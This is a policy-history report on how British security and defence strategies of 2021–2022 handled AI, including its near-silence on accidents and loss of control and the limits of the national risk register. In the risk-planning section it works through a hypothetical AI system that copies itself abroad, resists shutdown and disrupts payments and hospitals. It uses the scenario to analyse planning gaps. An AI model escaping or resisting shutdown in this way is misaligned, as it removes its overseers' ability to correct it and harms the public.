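# How British security and defence strategies of 2021 and 2022 treated advanced AI

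## How Britain makes security strategy, and what was known of AI in 2021

Between March 2021 and June 2022 the British government published five documents that set out, among other things, what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for national security. The broadest, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), is usually called the Integrated Review and covers security, defence, development and foreign policy together. The Defence Command Paper, a plan for the armed forces, came out six days later. The National AI Strategy, a ten-year civil plan, followed in September 2021. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published a Defence AI Strategy and a shorter statement on the safety, legality and ethics of military AI.

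In 2023 the government began to treat the safety of the most capable AI models as a separate task, with a taskforce, an international summit and an institute. The earlier documents may have contributed to this work, or they may have led officials to worry instead about falling behind other countries. Judging which is more likely requires some knowledge of how such documents are written and what the officials who wrote them could have known about AI.

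### What a strategic review is

In a defence review, a government looks ahead at the country's interests and the forces it needs to protect them. Officials survey the threats, and ministers then decide how to organise and equip the armed forces. The House of Commons Library's *A guide to previous British defence reviews* starts the modern series in 1957 and describes how the government widened the exercise in 2010 to include counter-terrorism, aid, diplomacy, and border and cyber security. According to King's College London's *The Integrated Review in Context*, that year's reforms also gave Britain its first National Security Adviser, a National Security Council (the committee in which ministers settle security policy together) and the expectation of a review every five years. The government did not keep to that cycle. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *In Search of Strategy* (2020)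 listed two extra reviews in 2018 alone, and one of the committee's witnesses spoke of "review fatigue" inside the ministry.

A review has no legal force, and Parliament does not pass it. According to *The UK Integrated Review, or the Unconditional Optimism of Political Leadership*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, a review is used to steer and limit decisions by civil servants and the military. The UK Government called the Integrated Review a "guide for action" and addressed it partly to departments outside the traditional security community.

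The Treasury sets departments' budgets in separate Spending Reviews, and it had settled the main sums before the Integrated Review appeared. An annex to the review lists these sums. Defence received a cash increase of over £24 billion across four years, and the ministry was to put at least £6.6 billion into research and development, including AI. The entry gives no separate figure for AI, so a reader cannot tell how much of the money went to AI or to making it safe. Johnstone (2021), in *Integrated review*, a report for the magazine Civil Service World, counted ten departments with projects on the list, in addition to the intelligence agencies. Each department then had to write a delivery plan, which ministers would use to check progress.

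The centre of government writes Britain's security strategy. In *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy*, a statement to Parliament in February 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson gave the job to a cross-departmental team in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business, and a small taskforce in his office, No 10. Both reported to him and to the National Security Council.

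The process was messier in practice. Jack Watling, in RUSI's *A Post Mortem of a Disintegrated Review*, describes a small Downing Street team that drafted the core of the review while the Ministry of Defence worked in parallel. The navy, army and air force had largely finished their proposals by July 2020, before No 10 had given them any real direction, and they spent early 2021 defending those proposals in a scramble over the Treasury's figures. Watling found the Integrated Review coherent and the Defence Command Paper "evidently rushed", with mistakes about which service operated which equipment. Because a handful of people could put a phrase into the Integrated Review, and many people wrote the Command Paper, a sentence on AI in either document does not prove that the whole of government supported it.

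### From the review to the AI strategies

A review sets broad aims, and narrower plans follow from them. *Bright Prospects* (Payne, 2022), a study of British military AI, gives an example. The Integrated Review set the aim of having a leading edge in AI. The UK Ministry of Defence responded with the Defence Command Paper, *Defence in a competitive age* (2021), and a year later with a detailed strategy for AI alone.

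That strategy also has origins in the civil side of government. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) listed a defence strategy among its actions for the next three months. When the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) finally came out, the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, presented it in his foreword as both a successor to the Integrated Review and a key part of the national plan.

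The UK Ministry of Defence published the Defence AI Strategy on 15 June 2022, about six months late and after Russia had invaded Ukraine. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2022), the companion statement, still refers in one place to a "Defence AI Strategy 2021", presumably a leftover from the missed deadline.

| Date | Document | Publisher | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2021 | Integrated Review | UK Government | Aims for security, defence, development and foreign policy to 2025 |
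| 22 March 2021 | Defence Command Paper | UK Ministry of Defence | Plan for the armed forces under the Integrated Review |
| 22 September 2021 | National AI Strategy | UK Government | Ten-year civil plan for AI |
| 15 June 2022 | Defence AI Strategy | UK Ministry of Defence | Plan for adopting AI and responding to its effects on security |
| June 2022 | Ambitious, Safe, Responsible | UK Ministry of Defence | Policy on the military's own use of AI |

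### AI as officials could see it

Most of the AI familiar to officials was built for a single task. In September 2021 the UK Government listed spam filters, media recommendations, navigation apps and checks on card payments as everyday examples. Its most prominent example was AlphaFold, a system from the London company DeepMind that in November 2020 had solved a 50-year-old problem in biology, predicting the shapes that proteins fold into.

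Military uses of AI were more modest. In May 2021, British soldiers in Estonia tried out a machine-learning program that processed data about terrain and surroundings to speed up planning. The UK Ministry of Defence counted this as the first use of AI on an army operation. The ministry divided the field into "AI Now" (mature techniques it could adopt at once) and "AI Next" (research that might pay off later). Payne observed that research was moving faster than the armed forces could adopt it.

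General-purpose language models existed, but few people outside the field had used one. The American company OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and developers had to apply for access. The program had 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and was trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Given a few examples in its instructions, it could draft an essay, translate a paragraph or write simple code without separate training for each task. It also produced false statements and made mistakes in longer sums.

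By spring 2022 the models were larger and noticeably better. Google's PaLM, announced that April, had 540 billion parameters and could solve more than half of a standard set of school maths problems when given worked examples. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned pictures and stacked blocks with a robot arm. The Defence AI Strategy appeared in June. ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public, came out on 30 November 2022, after all five documents had been published.

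It would be unfair to fault the strategies for failing to foresee ChatGPT's reception, but that does not excuse every omission. GPT-3 had been public for about nine months when the Integrated Review appeared, and researchers had been writing for years about the dangers of AI much more capable than any that then existed.

### Four kinds of risk

"AI risk" can mean several things that have little to do with one another. Sorting the dangers by cause gives four kinds.

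The simplest risk is misuse by adversaries, who use AI to help them do deliberate harm. The UK Ministry of Defence expected AI to let attackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks faster than human defenders could respond. Attacks on Britain's own AI also belong in this category, because an enemy who corrupts the data from which a British system learns causes that system to fail.

A military's own AI systems can cause accidents without any enemy involvement. The UK Ministry of Defence warned that some AI systems may behave unpredictably in new or complex surroundings, or as they continue to learn. It also said that a ship facing hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. Together, these points suggest that such a defence might mistake an airliner for a missile. The result would be terrible, but the crew could switch the system off and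 engineers could look for the fault.

Instability between states can arise even when every system does what its owner wants. If two rival navies each set their ships to answer an apparent attack within seconds, a manoeuvre that one side means as a warning could start an exchange of fire before either government hears of it. The UK Ministry of Defence was referring to this kind of risk when it wrote of "spirals of violence and escalation". Better testing by one navy would not remove the danger, because it comes from how the two forces interact.

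Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot correct. The worry mostly concerns systems far more capable than those of 2021, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Loss of control differs from an accident in that the remedy fails too, since a system able to pursue an aim across many situations may also be able to get round attempts to stop it. Being the first country to build such a system is no protection against losing control of it.

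The size of a harm is separate from its cause. A catastrophic risk threatens harm on a national or global scale, and an existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. More than one of the four causes could lead to either. When officials write "existential" without naming a cause, as the ministry did in 2022, a reader cannot assume that they mean loss of control. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, researchers who had commented on drafts, published a response titled *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. They thought it especially important for militaries to see that misuse by adversaries is only part of the problem, and that increasingly powerful systems could do harm nobody intended.

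### Security framing and competition framing

Giving an issue a security framing means presenting it as a matter of national security, which changes who handles it, how it is funded and how urgently it is treated. For example, the sale of a small British AI company to a foreign buyer is ordinarily handled by the owners and their lawyers. Once the government treats the sale as a security matter, a specialist unit examines it and ministers may block it, even though the company and its software have not changed.

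Competition framing is the form of security framing in which the main danger is falling behind rivals. A clear example is the UK Ministry of Defence's statement that Britain must excel at using technologies like AI or "increasingly fall behind our allies and competitors". If a targeting program is ready except for another year of tests, an official who fears falling behind sees the danger in the delay, while one who fears accidents sees it in skipping the tests. Both are concerned with national security, so a security framing need not push safety aside, and much depends on which danger officials put first.

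The Integrated Review's vocabulary leaned toward competition. "Strategic advantage" meant a lead in science and technology that brings economic, political and military power. "Systemic competition" meant rivalry between states and political systems over rules, technology, economics and security. Early readers disagreed about this emphasis. Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank, saw the idea of strategic competition as what made the review important (*The Integrated Review*, 2021). Mitchell (2021), in *‘Sound priorities, undermined by a narrow view of security and aid cuts’*, thought that a focus on competition could undermine British security, because British leadership could achieve more through cooperation. He was writing about foreign and defence policy in general, but the same disagreement arises over AI.

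### Two readings, and how to test them

On one reading, the documents prepared the government's turn to AI safety in 2023 by making it respectable for officials to write about AGI and existential risk, and by bringing ministries into contact with people who studied both. On the other, they tied AI so closely to national advantage that the government focused on building and buying capability and treated safety as a condition to meet along the way.

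If officials or advisers who worked on AI risk in 2021 and 2022 went on to run the work of 2023, that would be strong evidence that the earlier effort helped prepare for it. Institutions matter in the same way. The UK Government planned to set up teams within a year to scan the horizon and make government more aware of AI safety. A working team of that kind by the end of 2022 would support the first reading. If the units for adopting AI grew while the safety team declined or never appeared, that would support the second.

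Wording is weaker evidence, since a phrase can pass from one document to the next without anyone acting on it, but it can show who was talking to whom. Whittlestone and colleagues' response to the Defence AI Strategy contains evidence for both readings. They recognised their own recommendations in the strategy, including the reference to existential risk. They had an interest in claiming influence, but they also knew what they had told the ministry. However, they worried about the strategy's insistence on adopting AI "at pace", because existing methods of assurance (the testing and documentation meant to show that a system is safe and works as intended) were often not good enough for modern AI.

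Spending is harder to fake, but a finding that the ministry spent far more on adopting AI than on studying its dangers would prove little, because armed forces buy equipment, which is expensive. The second reading needs stronger evidence, such as money or staff moved from work on risk to work on capability, or warnings that officials set aside because they feared rivals.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, after the last of the five documents, so almost anything the government did in 2023 could be a response to it. Work on AI safety that began before the release is therefore stronger evidence of preparation than work that began after it. It is also possible that the government would have acted much the same in 2023 without the documents.

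## The Integrated Review of March 2021: AI as a source of national advantage

The Integrated Review gives AI a prominent place but little discussion. The prime minister's vision for 2030, near the front, describes Britain as a "Science and Tech Superpower" with a leading edge in critical fields, and gives AI as the only example. The term appears about two dozen times in the roughly 100 pages that follow, with more than half of those mentions in a single text box. By comparison, Policy Exchange counted over 70 mentions of space.

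### Where AI sits among the four objectives

The UK Government set itself four objectives for the years to 2025. The first was "sustaining strategic advantage through science and technology". The others were to shape the international order (the rules and institutions through which states deal with one another), to strengthen security and defence, and to build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from shocks such as pandemics and floods.

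AI appears mostly in the first chapter, which contains the text box on AI and the method for deciding which technologies Britain should try to lead in. In the second chapter, AI is one example of a field where Britain wants influence so that it can help write the rules. In the third, the armed forces are to adopt AI faster. The resilience chapter does not mention AI at all, which matters because that chapter covers dangers that can arise without an enemy, such as climate change and new diseases.

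### From technology to power

The Integrated Review's case for a national lead in technology starts from the claim that the ability to develop and use science and technology is becoming a "metric of global power", because it brings economic, political and military advantages. A country with a strong AI industry, for instance, can tax that industry, equip its armed forces from it and decide which foreign customers it may sell to.

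The government then argued that competition for this kind of power was getting harder. The technology superpowers were spending to keep their lead, and many more countries could now compete. Large technology companies were growing stronger by absorbing smaller firms' inventions. Some states were using their whole economies to support favoured firms in order to dominate critical fields. The passage does not name China, but the government calls it a "systemic competitor" elsewhere in the review.

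The government also expected technology to develop faster than international governance, and states to compete over the standards that would fill the gap. It thought that countries with an edge in the technology would have the most say in setting them, so it described strategic advantage as "the foundation for our approach" to rule-making.

The government considered this particularly urgent for Britain because of a familiar weakness. British researchers had good ideas, but support ran out before companies could sell them, and the companies or their patents sometimes went abroad. The government therefore promised an "active approach". It would raise research spending across the economy to 2.4% of GDP by 2027, put at least £800 million into a new agency for high-risk research, make it easier for foreign scientists to settle, and intervene when a foreign investment threatened national security.

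Two steps in this argument are weaker than the rest. The first is that Britain should try to lead in technology because technology brings power. A medium-sized country may do better to buy what others invent, a problem the government saw and had an answer to, discussed below. The second step, that leading in a technology lets a country write its rules, is more doubtful. In April 2021, a month after the review, the European Union proposed a law on AI that relied on the size of its market rather than any lead over American or Chinese firms. Still, a country with no AI companies may well struggle to regulate AI, since it has few people who understand the systems.

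The Integrated Review's argument about national advantage does not depend on what AI is or how it behaves. It applies equally well to quantum computing and engineering biology, which have their own text boxes beside the one on AI. Because the argument is about which country is ahead, it does not address what happens when a technology goes wrong for the leading country.

### Own, collaborate, access

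The government addressed the problem of Britain's size with the "own-collaborate-access" framework, which it would use to choose its approach to each technology. Britain would *own* a technology where it had both leadership and ownership of new developments, from discovery through to large-scale manufacture and sale. It would *collaborate* where it had something unique to offer partners. Everywhere else it would seek *access* through deals, investments and relationships. The government saw itself as an enabler and customer of private companies, so owning a technology did not mean nationalising it.

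The review set two tests for deciding which fields to prioritise. The first was how much a technology could benefit the economy and society or help with pressing global problems. The second was whether Britain could realistically lead in the field, or whether relying on suppliers outside its alliances would carry "unacceptable risks to our national interests".

The government named AI as one of three fields for this treatment, but it did not publish which parts of AI it would own, collaborate on or access. Officials might have divided them as follows. Suppose an intelligence agency wanted a language model to help its analysts. Britain would want to own the final stage, in which engineers adapt the model to secret files, because it could not show those files to a foreign supplier. It might collaborate with the United States on ways of testing the model, since agencies in both countries would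 rely on the results. It would have to settle for access to the chips, because American firms designed the most advanced ones and factories in Taiwan made them. A single product could thus fall into all three categories, and the government conceded that owning a technology would always involve some collaboration and access.

DeepMind is a harder case. The London company was among the best AI laboratories in the world, but Google had owned it since 2014, so it gave Britain a share of the leadership in AI without ownership. Because the framework puts leadership and ownership under one heading, it gives officials little help with the country's most important AI company.

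The framework is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it is a narrow way to think about danger because its two tests cover only the risk of depending on the wrong supplier. A British-owned system that behaved unpredictably would pass both. The government mentioned ethics in a nearby passage, but mainly as a help to business. It wanted ethical and legal frameworks that "foster public trust and early adoption".

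### The text box and the defence money

The text box on AI mostly lists Britain's assets. Britain has "an early lead", thanks to its research, start-ups and history in computing. The vision for 2030 treats the leading edge as something Britain has yet to reach, so the drafters may not have agreed on how far along it was. The Office for AI, a small government policy unit, drives policy alongside the AI Council, a committee of outside experts. A partnership of nearly £1 billion between government, industry and universities pays for training and research, including fellowships for leading scientists.

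The box also mentions supporting the "effective and ethical adoption" of AI and finding ways to work with other countries on research, ethics and regulation. On security, it describes growing investments as "rapidly advancing AI capabilities in autonomy, cyber security, logistics and intelligence". It ends with a promise to review what the country would need from AI over the next decade, so that Britain "stays ahead of growing international competition". The prospect of other countries catching up is the closest the box comes to naming a danger.

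Two chapters of the Integrated Review list what the defence research budget of at least £6.6 billion over four years is for. Both lists include space, directed energy weapons (such as lasers) and fast missiles, and the longer one adds cyber, quantum technologies and engineering biology. Neither includes AI. Only the annex on spending links AI to the budget, referring to research into "AI and other battle-winning technologies". The government still made commitments on AI that it did not make for most of the listed fields. Directly after the longer list, it promised a defence strategy for AI alone and a new centre to "accelerate the adoption of this technology" across all of the military's activities.

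By March 2021 the government intended both the strategy and the centre to promote the adoption of AI. At this stage, neither had a remit to identify where AI was too unreliable to use.

### The risks in the review

The government also saw dangers in new technology, which it mentioned at various points in the review. The table lists them, except those that concern only space or telecoms networks. "Strategic stability", in the fifth row, means that no nuclear-armed state has reason to think it would gain by striking first.

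| Danger | What the government expected | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Hostile states and others spread falsehoods online | An online safety law, media literacy, a counter-disinformation unit |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | Surveillance tools become easier to get, and authoritarian states use them for political control | Defence of human rights online, secure and ethical use of data |
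| Job loss | Automation changes the labour market and weakens social cohesion | Help for people whose jobs disappear |
| Gaps in global rules | Technology outruns international governance, and states compete to set standards | Diplomacy on standards, an international Future Tech Forum |
| Strategic instability | New military technologies make conflict likelier and more intense, and upset strategic stability | Crisis exercises, talks between states with and without nuclear weapons |
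| Spread of weapons | Technology opens new routes to chemical, biological and other advanced weapons | Export controls, changes to international agreements |
| Crime | Organised criminals use new technology and adapt faster than governments | A stronger National Crime Agency, blocking of malicious activity online |
| Dependence and theft | Britain relies on unfriendly suppliers, or rivals take its research | The own-collaborate-access framework, checks on foreign investment |

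The list is respectable, and AI is relevant to every row. Yet officials nearly always wrote "technology", "new technologies" or "automation", and no sentence in the review that names AI also names a harm it might cause. For example, the row on weapons would cover a program that helped a terrorist group design a pathogen, but the review does not make that connection.

The Integrated Review gives misuse by adversaries by far the most attention of the four kinds of AI risk that the opening section separated by cause. It discusses instability between states in general terms, but does not discuss accidents with AI, loss of control, or weapons that choose their own targets. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "loss of control" do not appear. The Review mentions "autonomy" in connection with AI only as something British investment is advancing.

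The Integrated Review's footnote defining biosecurity covers the accidental release of dangerous material from a laboratory, a case of technology causing harm without an enemy. The review does not apply this idea to AI anywhere.

This silence is weak evidence that nobody in government was worried. The review covered subjects from fisheries to famine, so it had to leave most things out, and the government said that more detailed strategies would follow. The National AI Strategy, published six months later, did contain a passage on AGI, so the subject was not off limits in Whitehall. The silence is better evidence of which worries had reached the people who set the overall direction. The later AI strategies started from a text in which the danger was falling behind.

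### The future of humanity

The government did warn of catastrophe on other subjects. It described climate change and biodiversity loss as challenges that "if left unchecked threaten the future of humanity", and made them its first international priority. It backed this with £11.6 billion in climate finance for other countries and a UN summit in Glasgow that November. It was also willing to work with China on climate, biodiversity and pandemics despite their rivalry, but did not include AI among the subjects for cooperation.

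The Foreign Office minister Lord Ahmad made the same distinction when he opened a House of Lords debate on the review on 22 April 2021. He spoke of "existential threats to our climate, biodiversity and health" (Parallel Parliament, *All 23 Lords Chamber debates in the Lords on 22nd Apr 2021*, 2021). He grouped AI separately, with cyber and data, as part of a rapid change that was reshaping threats and opportunities.

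The review could have mentioned the danger from advanced AI without giving it the same weight as climate change. Its resilience chapter has a line about preparing for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events", and a mention of AI there would have committed the government to very little. Equal treatment would have been odd, because climate scientists could give ministers figures. The review reports that annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry had risen from five billion tonnes in 1950 to more than 36 billion in 2019, and that existing policies pointed to about 3.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century. Nobody could offer a comparable figure for the danger from advanced AI, and experts disagreed about whether there was any danger.

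### The nuclear clause

The passage in the review with the most serious implications for emerging technology may be the one on Britain's nuclear assurance, where AI does not appear by name. Under this assurance, Britain has long promised publicly not to use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them, against countries that have none of their own, have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and are complying with it.

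The Integrated Review repeated Britain's promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that are party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the government reserved the right to review that promise if the future threat from weapons of mass destruction, or from "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made it necessary. The previous full review, in 2015, had contained a similar reservation about chemical and biological weapons but had not mentioned emerging technologies.

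In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Reid, a former defence secretary and a supporter of nuclear deterrence, asked whether the clause left open a nuclear response to any form of aggression, including aggression through technology or cyberattack. He accepted that some ambiguity helps deterrence, because an enemy who is unsure of the response has to be careful. But he warned that too much ambiguity becomes "confusing and, frankly, incredible", and so fails to deter.

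The wording is narrower than Reid's question suggests. The government reserved only a right to review the promise, which is a step short of withdrawing it. The technology would also have to do damage on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, so an ordinary cyberattack on a bank would not qualify. But the government gave no examples and set no threshold. It said in the same section that it would stay "deliberately ambiguous" about when it might use nuclear weapons, so ministers had already decided not to answer Reid's question precisely.

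One form of AI that might qualify is a large swarm of cheap armed drones that find and kill people without a human operator. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described scalable weapons of this sort in a BBC Reith Lecture later in 2021, and in April 2024 a peer cited his warning of destruction on a mass scale, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). If a state without nuclear weapons built such a swarm, the clause would let Britain reconsider its promise to that state. Deterrence can work in this case because a government controls the weapon and can weigh up the consequences of using it, but it would not work against a system that has escaped its operators' control.

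Technology was also one of the government's reasons for having more nuclear warheads. In 2010 ministers had planned to cut the stockpile to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. The review raised the ceiling to 260, citing among other things a "developing range of technological and doctrinal threats", but again did not say which technologies it meant.

Lord King, another former defence secretary, was more specific about AI than the government had been. He told the Lords that submarine crews and their commanders now faced cyberwarfare, AI and deepfakes (convincing fake audio and video), which made a fatal misreading more likely. He urged ministers to back a French effort to set up dependable hotlines between the leaders of nuclear states. The instability he worried about can arise even when every weapon works as its owner intends, and with AI no more advanced than what existed in 2021.

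### John Bew and the idea of a threat

John Bew, a historian whom Boris Johnson had appointed as his foreign affairs adviser in 2019, led the writing of the review. Policy Exchange, where Bew had run a programme on Britain's place in the world, set out the thinking behind the text in some detail. It had reason to play up a former colleague's influence, and its commentary mostly lists its own reports that the government had followed. But Lord Ricketts, who had coordinated the 2010 review, also credited Bew by name in the Lords, along with the officials who worked on the 2021 review.

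Policy Exchange preferred the "threat-based" approach to strategy that it found in the review to the older, "risk-based" one. In the risk-based approach, officials sort possible misfortunes into categories and prepare for each. The think tank called this "by definition un-strategic" because it was passive and neglected causes. In the threat-based approach, officials begin with long-term rivals and work out how to compete with them. Policy Exchange also welcomed the review's support for "net assessment", an American method of measuring a country's capabilities against those of its rivals.

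This distinction may explain much of the treatment of AI. A threat, in this sense, comes from someone. China's AI programme fits this definition, and a net assessment could compare it with Britain's. The failure of a British system in an unfamiliar situation is not part of anyone's strategy, so it would appear only on the kind of list that Policy Exchange thought officials should stop relying on.

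This explanation is only partial, because the review kept more of the traditional risk-based thinking than its admirers suggested. In the resilience chapter, the government committed to considering "threats and hazards in the round", whether malicious or not. AI accidents would have fit in that chapter, but the review placed AI in the chapter on competition.

An annex to the Integrated Review describes more than 450 responses to a public call for evidence, discussions with academics from over 30 institutions, and "red teams" that attacked the emerging conclusions from the point of view of allies and adversaries. Red teaming of this kind is good at exposing what a rival might do, but less suited to finding dangers that both sides face.

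### Complaints about priorities

The most common criticism in the Lords was that the government had refused to set priorities. Ricketts called the review "a long laundry list of worthy goals" and pointed out that in 2010 and 2015 the government had published ranked lists of the main risks to Britain. Baroness Anelay, who chaired the Lords committee on international relations and defence, found the review too general. Lord Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO, thought it lacked a prioritised plan for putting it into practice. In a journal article that June, *Global Britain in a competitive age* (Strachan, 2021), the military historian Hew Strachan similarly judged the review aspirational but light on specific policies and delivery.

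The government had anticipated some of this criticism. It wrote that the review was meant to provide "handrails" for later decisions, and that the framework was deliberately flexible because further strategies and spending rounds would settle the details. It also had a secret ranked assessment of risks, a public version of which had come out in December 2020. This defence is fair but limited, and it confirms Ricketts's point that ministers had put off the hard choices. That summer, they began to set up a process for making the scientific choices, with a new ministerial council on science and technology.

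Because the government did not rank the risks in the review, a reader cannot tell whether officials considered AI accidents or loss of control of AI and gave them low priority, or never considered them.

Peers who mentioned AI mostly treated it as military equipment. Lord Tunnicliffe, for the Labour opposition, objected to cutting the army while investing in AI and cyber, arguing that new technology would never entirely replace soldiers on the ground. Lord Howell, a Conservative, thought drones and AI called for fewer but more skilled troops. Neither asked whether the technology was safe to rely on.

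Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, feared that the "seductive nature of technical novelty" had led ministers to take the risk of a smaller force too soon. He also asked what ethical, moral and legal framework would govern Britain's deployment of autonomous weapons and use of AI. The Ministry of Defence published its policy on the ethics of military AI fourteen months later.

### Lord Clement-Jones on ethics

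The fullest criticism of the review's approach to AI came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chaired a cross-party parliamentary group on AI. He signed up for the April debate but withdrew, then published his objections in the PoliticsHome article *Government must resolve AI ethical issues in the Integrated Review*.

His main criticism concerned autonomous weapons. He called the approach to controlling them "wholly inadequate" and complained that the Ministry of Defence had no working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, even though NATO had defined "autonomous". A government that has not decided what counts as an autonomous weapon cannot easily promise to limit such weapons, or show that it has kept the promise.

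He also found a contradiction, asking how the government's wish to work with other countries on the ethics and regulation of AI fitted with its forecast of intense competition over rules and standards. One possible answer, based on the review, is that Britain would cooperate with like-minded democracies and compete with authoritarian states. That makes sense for surveillance or censorship, where the two groups want different things, but it works poorly when every state has an interest in avoiding the same accident, which is how the government itself reasoned about pandemics.

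Clement-Jones also went beyond the review by naming GPT-3 and warning that such language systems could easily spread and amplify disinformation. He argued that AI could make other hazards more likely by interacting with other technologies. Both points belonged under resilience, where the government had left AI out. A well-informed outsider could therefore connect AI to resilience within weeks of the review's publication, using only public information.

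In November 2021, the minister answering on the weapons question in the Lords said that Britain was taking part in UN discussions but was "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The minister argued that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, already provided a robust framework, and that it made more sense to regulate a weapon's effects than the technology inside it. This argument has some merit, since the law forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, but it does not settle how a commander can know in advance what a learning system will do. A peer called the reply "pretty disappointing" and said that it put Britain at odds with nearly 70 countries, despite what the government had written in the review.

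Campaigners also contrasted the review's language with the government's conduct. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the work of the United Nations, quoted the review as saying that Britain was at the forefront of the debate on responsible AI and autonomy. The charity welcomed this statement, but no such sentence appears in the published text. It complained that Britain's response lacked urgency and hoped ministers would support a new treaty at a UN meeting that December. Clement-Jones was still making a similar criticism in April 2024. According to Parallel Parliament, he told the Lords that the review had made "lofty commitments" on ethical AI but that Britain had yet to endorse any limits on the use of autonomous weapons.

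## Catastrophic risk in British national risk planning, 2021–2022

The Integrated Review left AI out of its chapter on resilience, but the chapter made commitments that could have brought AI into national risk planning later. The UK Government undertook to prepare for all kinds of risk, even very unlikely ones, and to review how it assesses national risks. The assessment matters because once it lists a danger, a named department has to plan for it and a secretary of state answers for the plan.

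### How officials score a national risk

The National Security Risk Assessment is a classified list of risks that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a team in the Cabinet Office, compiled every two years. The 2019 version listed about 130 risks, according to the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The government also publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), published three months before the Integrated Review, groups the risks under 38 headings, from heatwaves to attacks on transport.

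Each department identifies risks in its own policy area and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. This is the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely variations. Experts and scientific advisers challenge the draft, the department scores it for likelihood and impact, and ministers sign off the result.

The likelihood score is the chance of the scenario happening in the next year, and officials consider only risks that could plausibly occur within two years. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they assess the enemy's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. The scale has five steps, and HM Government described each as five times more likely than the one below (the Lords committee gave a factor of ten for the classified version).

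Officials rate a risk's impact by scoring seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and combining the scores into a single number. These include harm to people, economic damage and damage to foreign relations. The top level starts at roughly 1,000 deaths in Britain or £10 billion in losses and has no upper limit.

COVID-19 showed that the method could badly underestimate a risk. In the 2017 register, officials put the worst case for a new infectious disease, such as a novel coronavirus, at up to 100 deaths. The House of Lords committee noted that Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19 by mid-November 2021. The head of the secretariat had told the committee that other governments regarded the British assessment as a gold standard. The committee's chair recalled this remark with some irony when the House of Lords (2023) debated the report.

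The pandemic also showed that listing a risk does not guarantee preparation for it. Pandemic flu had been in the top tier of risks for a decade, yet the government had not implemented the main lessons of a large exercise it ran in 2016. An entry for AI in 2021 would likewise have been only a first step towards preparing for it.

### AI in the December 2020 register

AI is not one of the register's 38 headings. It appears in a passage on long-term trends, which officials said they had not scored. They expected AI and quantum technologies to change the economy and the nature of work, thought much of the change might be beneficial, and advised that everyone "remain aware". Cyber attacks and disinformation have their own entries, and either could cover the use of AI as a tool.

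The classified assessment may have covered more than the public version. Each heading in the public version can cover several separate scenarios, partly because some are too sensitive to publish. The Lords committee read one of the two classified versions but did not disclose its contents.

### One scenario, worked through

Suppose that in early 2021 an official had proposed a scenario that no AI system of that year could have carried out. A company trains a general-purpose AI system that can write and run software. During testing, the system copies itself onto rented computers abroad and resists the company's attempts to shut it down. In the process, it disables card payments and hospital records across Britain for several weeks.

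The first difficulty would have been deciding which department was responsible for the risk. Two departments shared the Office for AI, but the damage would fall on banks and hospitals, which were the responsibility of two others. Under the method, departments look for risks in their own areas, whereas this risk arises in one department's area and causes damage in another's.

Whichever department took on the AI risk would have had to write a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. Following the instruction to discount highly unlikely variations, the department would probably have left out the AI's escape and its resistance to shutdown, because nobody had seen either. That would have left a faulty program crashing a payment network, a risk the register already covered under "system failures".

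If officials had kept the full scenario, they would have had to estimate its likelihood, and neither of their two methods fits. They could not count past cases, because there are none, or assess an attacker's intent, because the company means no harm. The House of Lords committee found that even for risks already on the list, estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

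The time limit would have done the most to understate the risk. To use invented figures, if the chance of this event were 1 in 10,000 in the first year and grew by half each year as AI improved, it would be about 1 in 4,000 over two years, 1 in 760 over five and 1 in 12 over fifteen. An official who looked only two years ahead would see a remote possibility, even though the same forecast over fifteen years shows a risk that a minister should hear about.

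The top of the impact scale is open-ended, so an event that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 20 million can both score 5 for deaths. The argument for worrying about advanced AI rests heavily on events of the second size, but these get no higher impact score to offset a low likelihood.

The 2020 register includes large chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks even though they are unlikely. Those attacks, however, involve known weapons and known enemies, and officials have decades of practice in judging them. The register omits scenarios that are unlikely in the current year, have never happened and have no enemy behind them.

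The government bases its planning assumptions on consequences that many risks share. A hospital that loses its records needs the same help whatever the cause, so planners might argue that AI does not need its own entry. The assumptions would help in the first days of such a crisis, but they do nothing to prevent it, and a loss of control might continue after the backup systems come on. It would be easiest to act before the company runs its test, but a plan based on consequences makes nobody responsible for doing so.

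### What the Lords heard and recommended

The House of Lords committee heard much of this criticism in January 2021, two months before the Integrated Review appeared, in a session on technology whose witnesses included two Cambridge researchers (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Stephen Cave, who ran a centre on the future of intelligence, argued that AI was a general technology, like steam, and that looking for a discrete AI risk to put in a chart beside flooding was "the wrong approach". He said a committee studying steam engines 200 years earlier might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of warfare. He wanted officials to start with a few bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI made each more likely.

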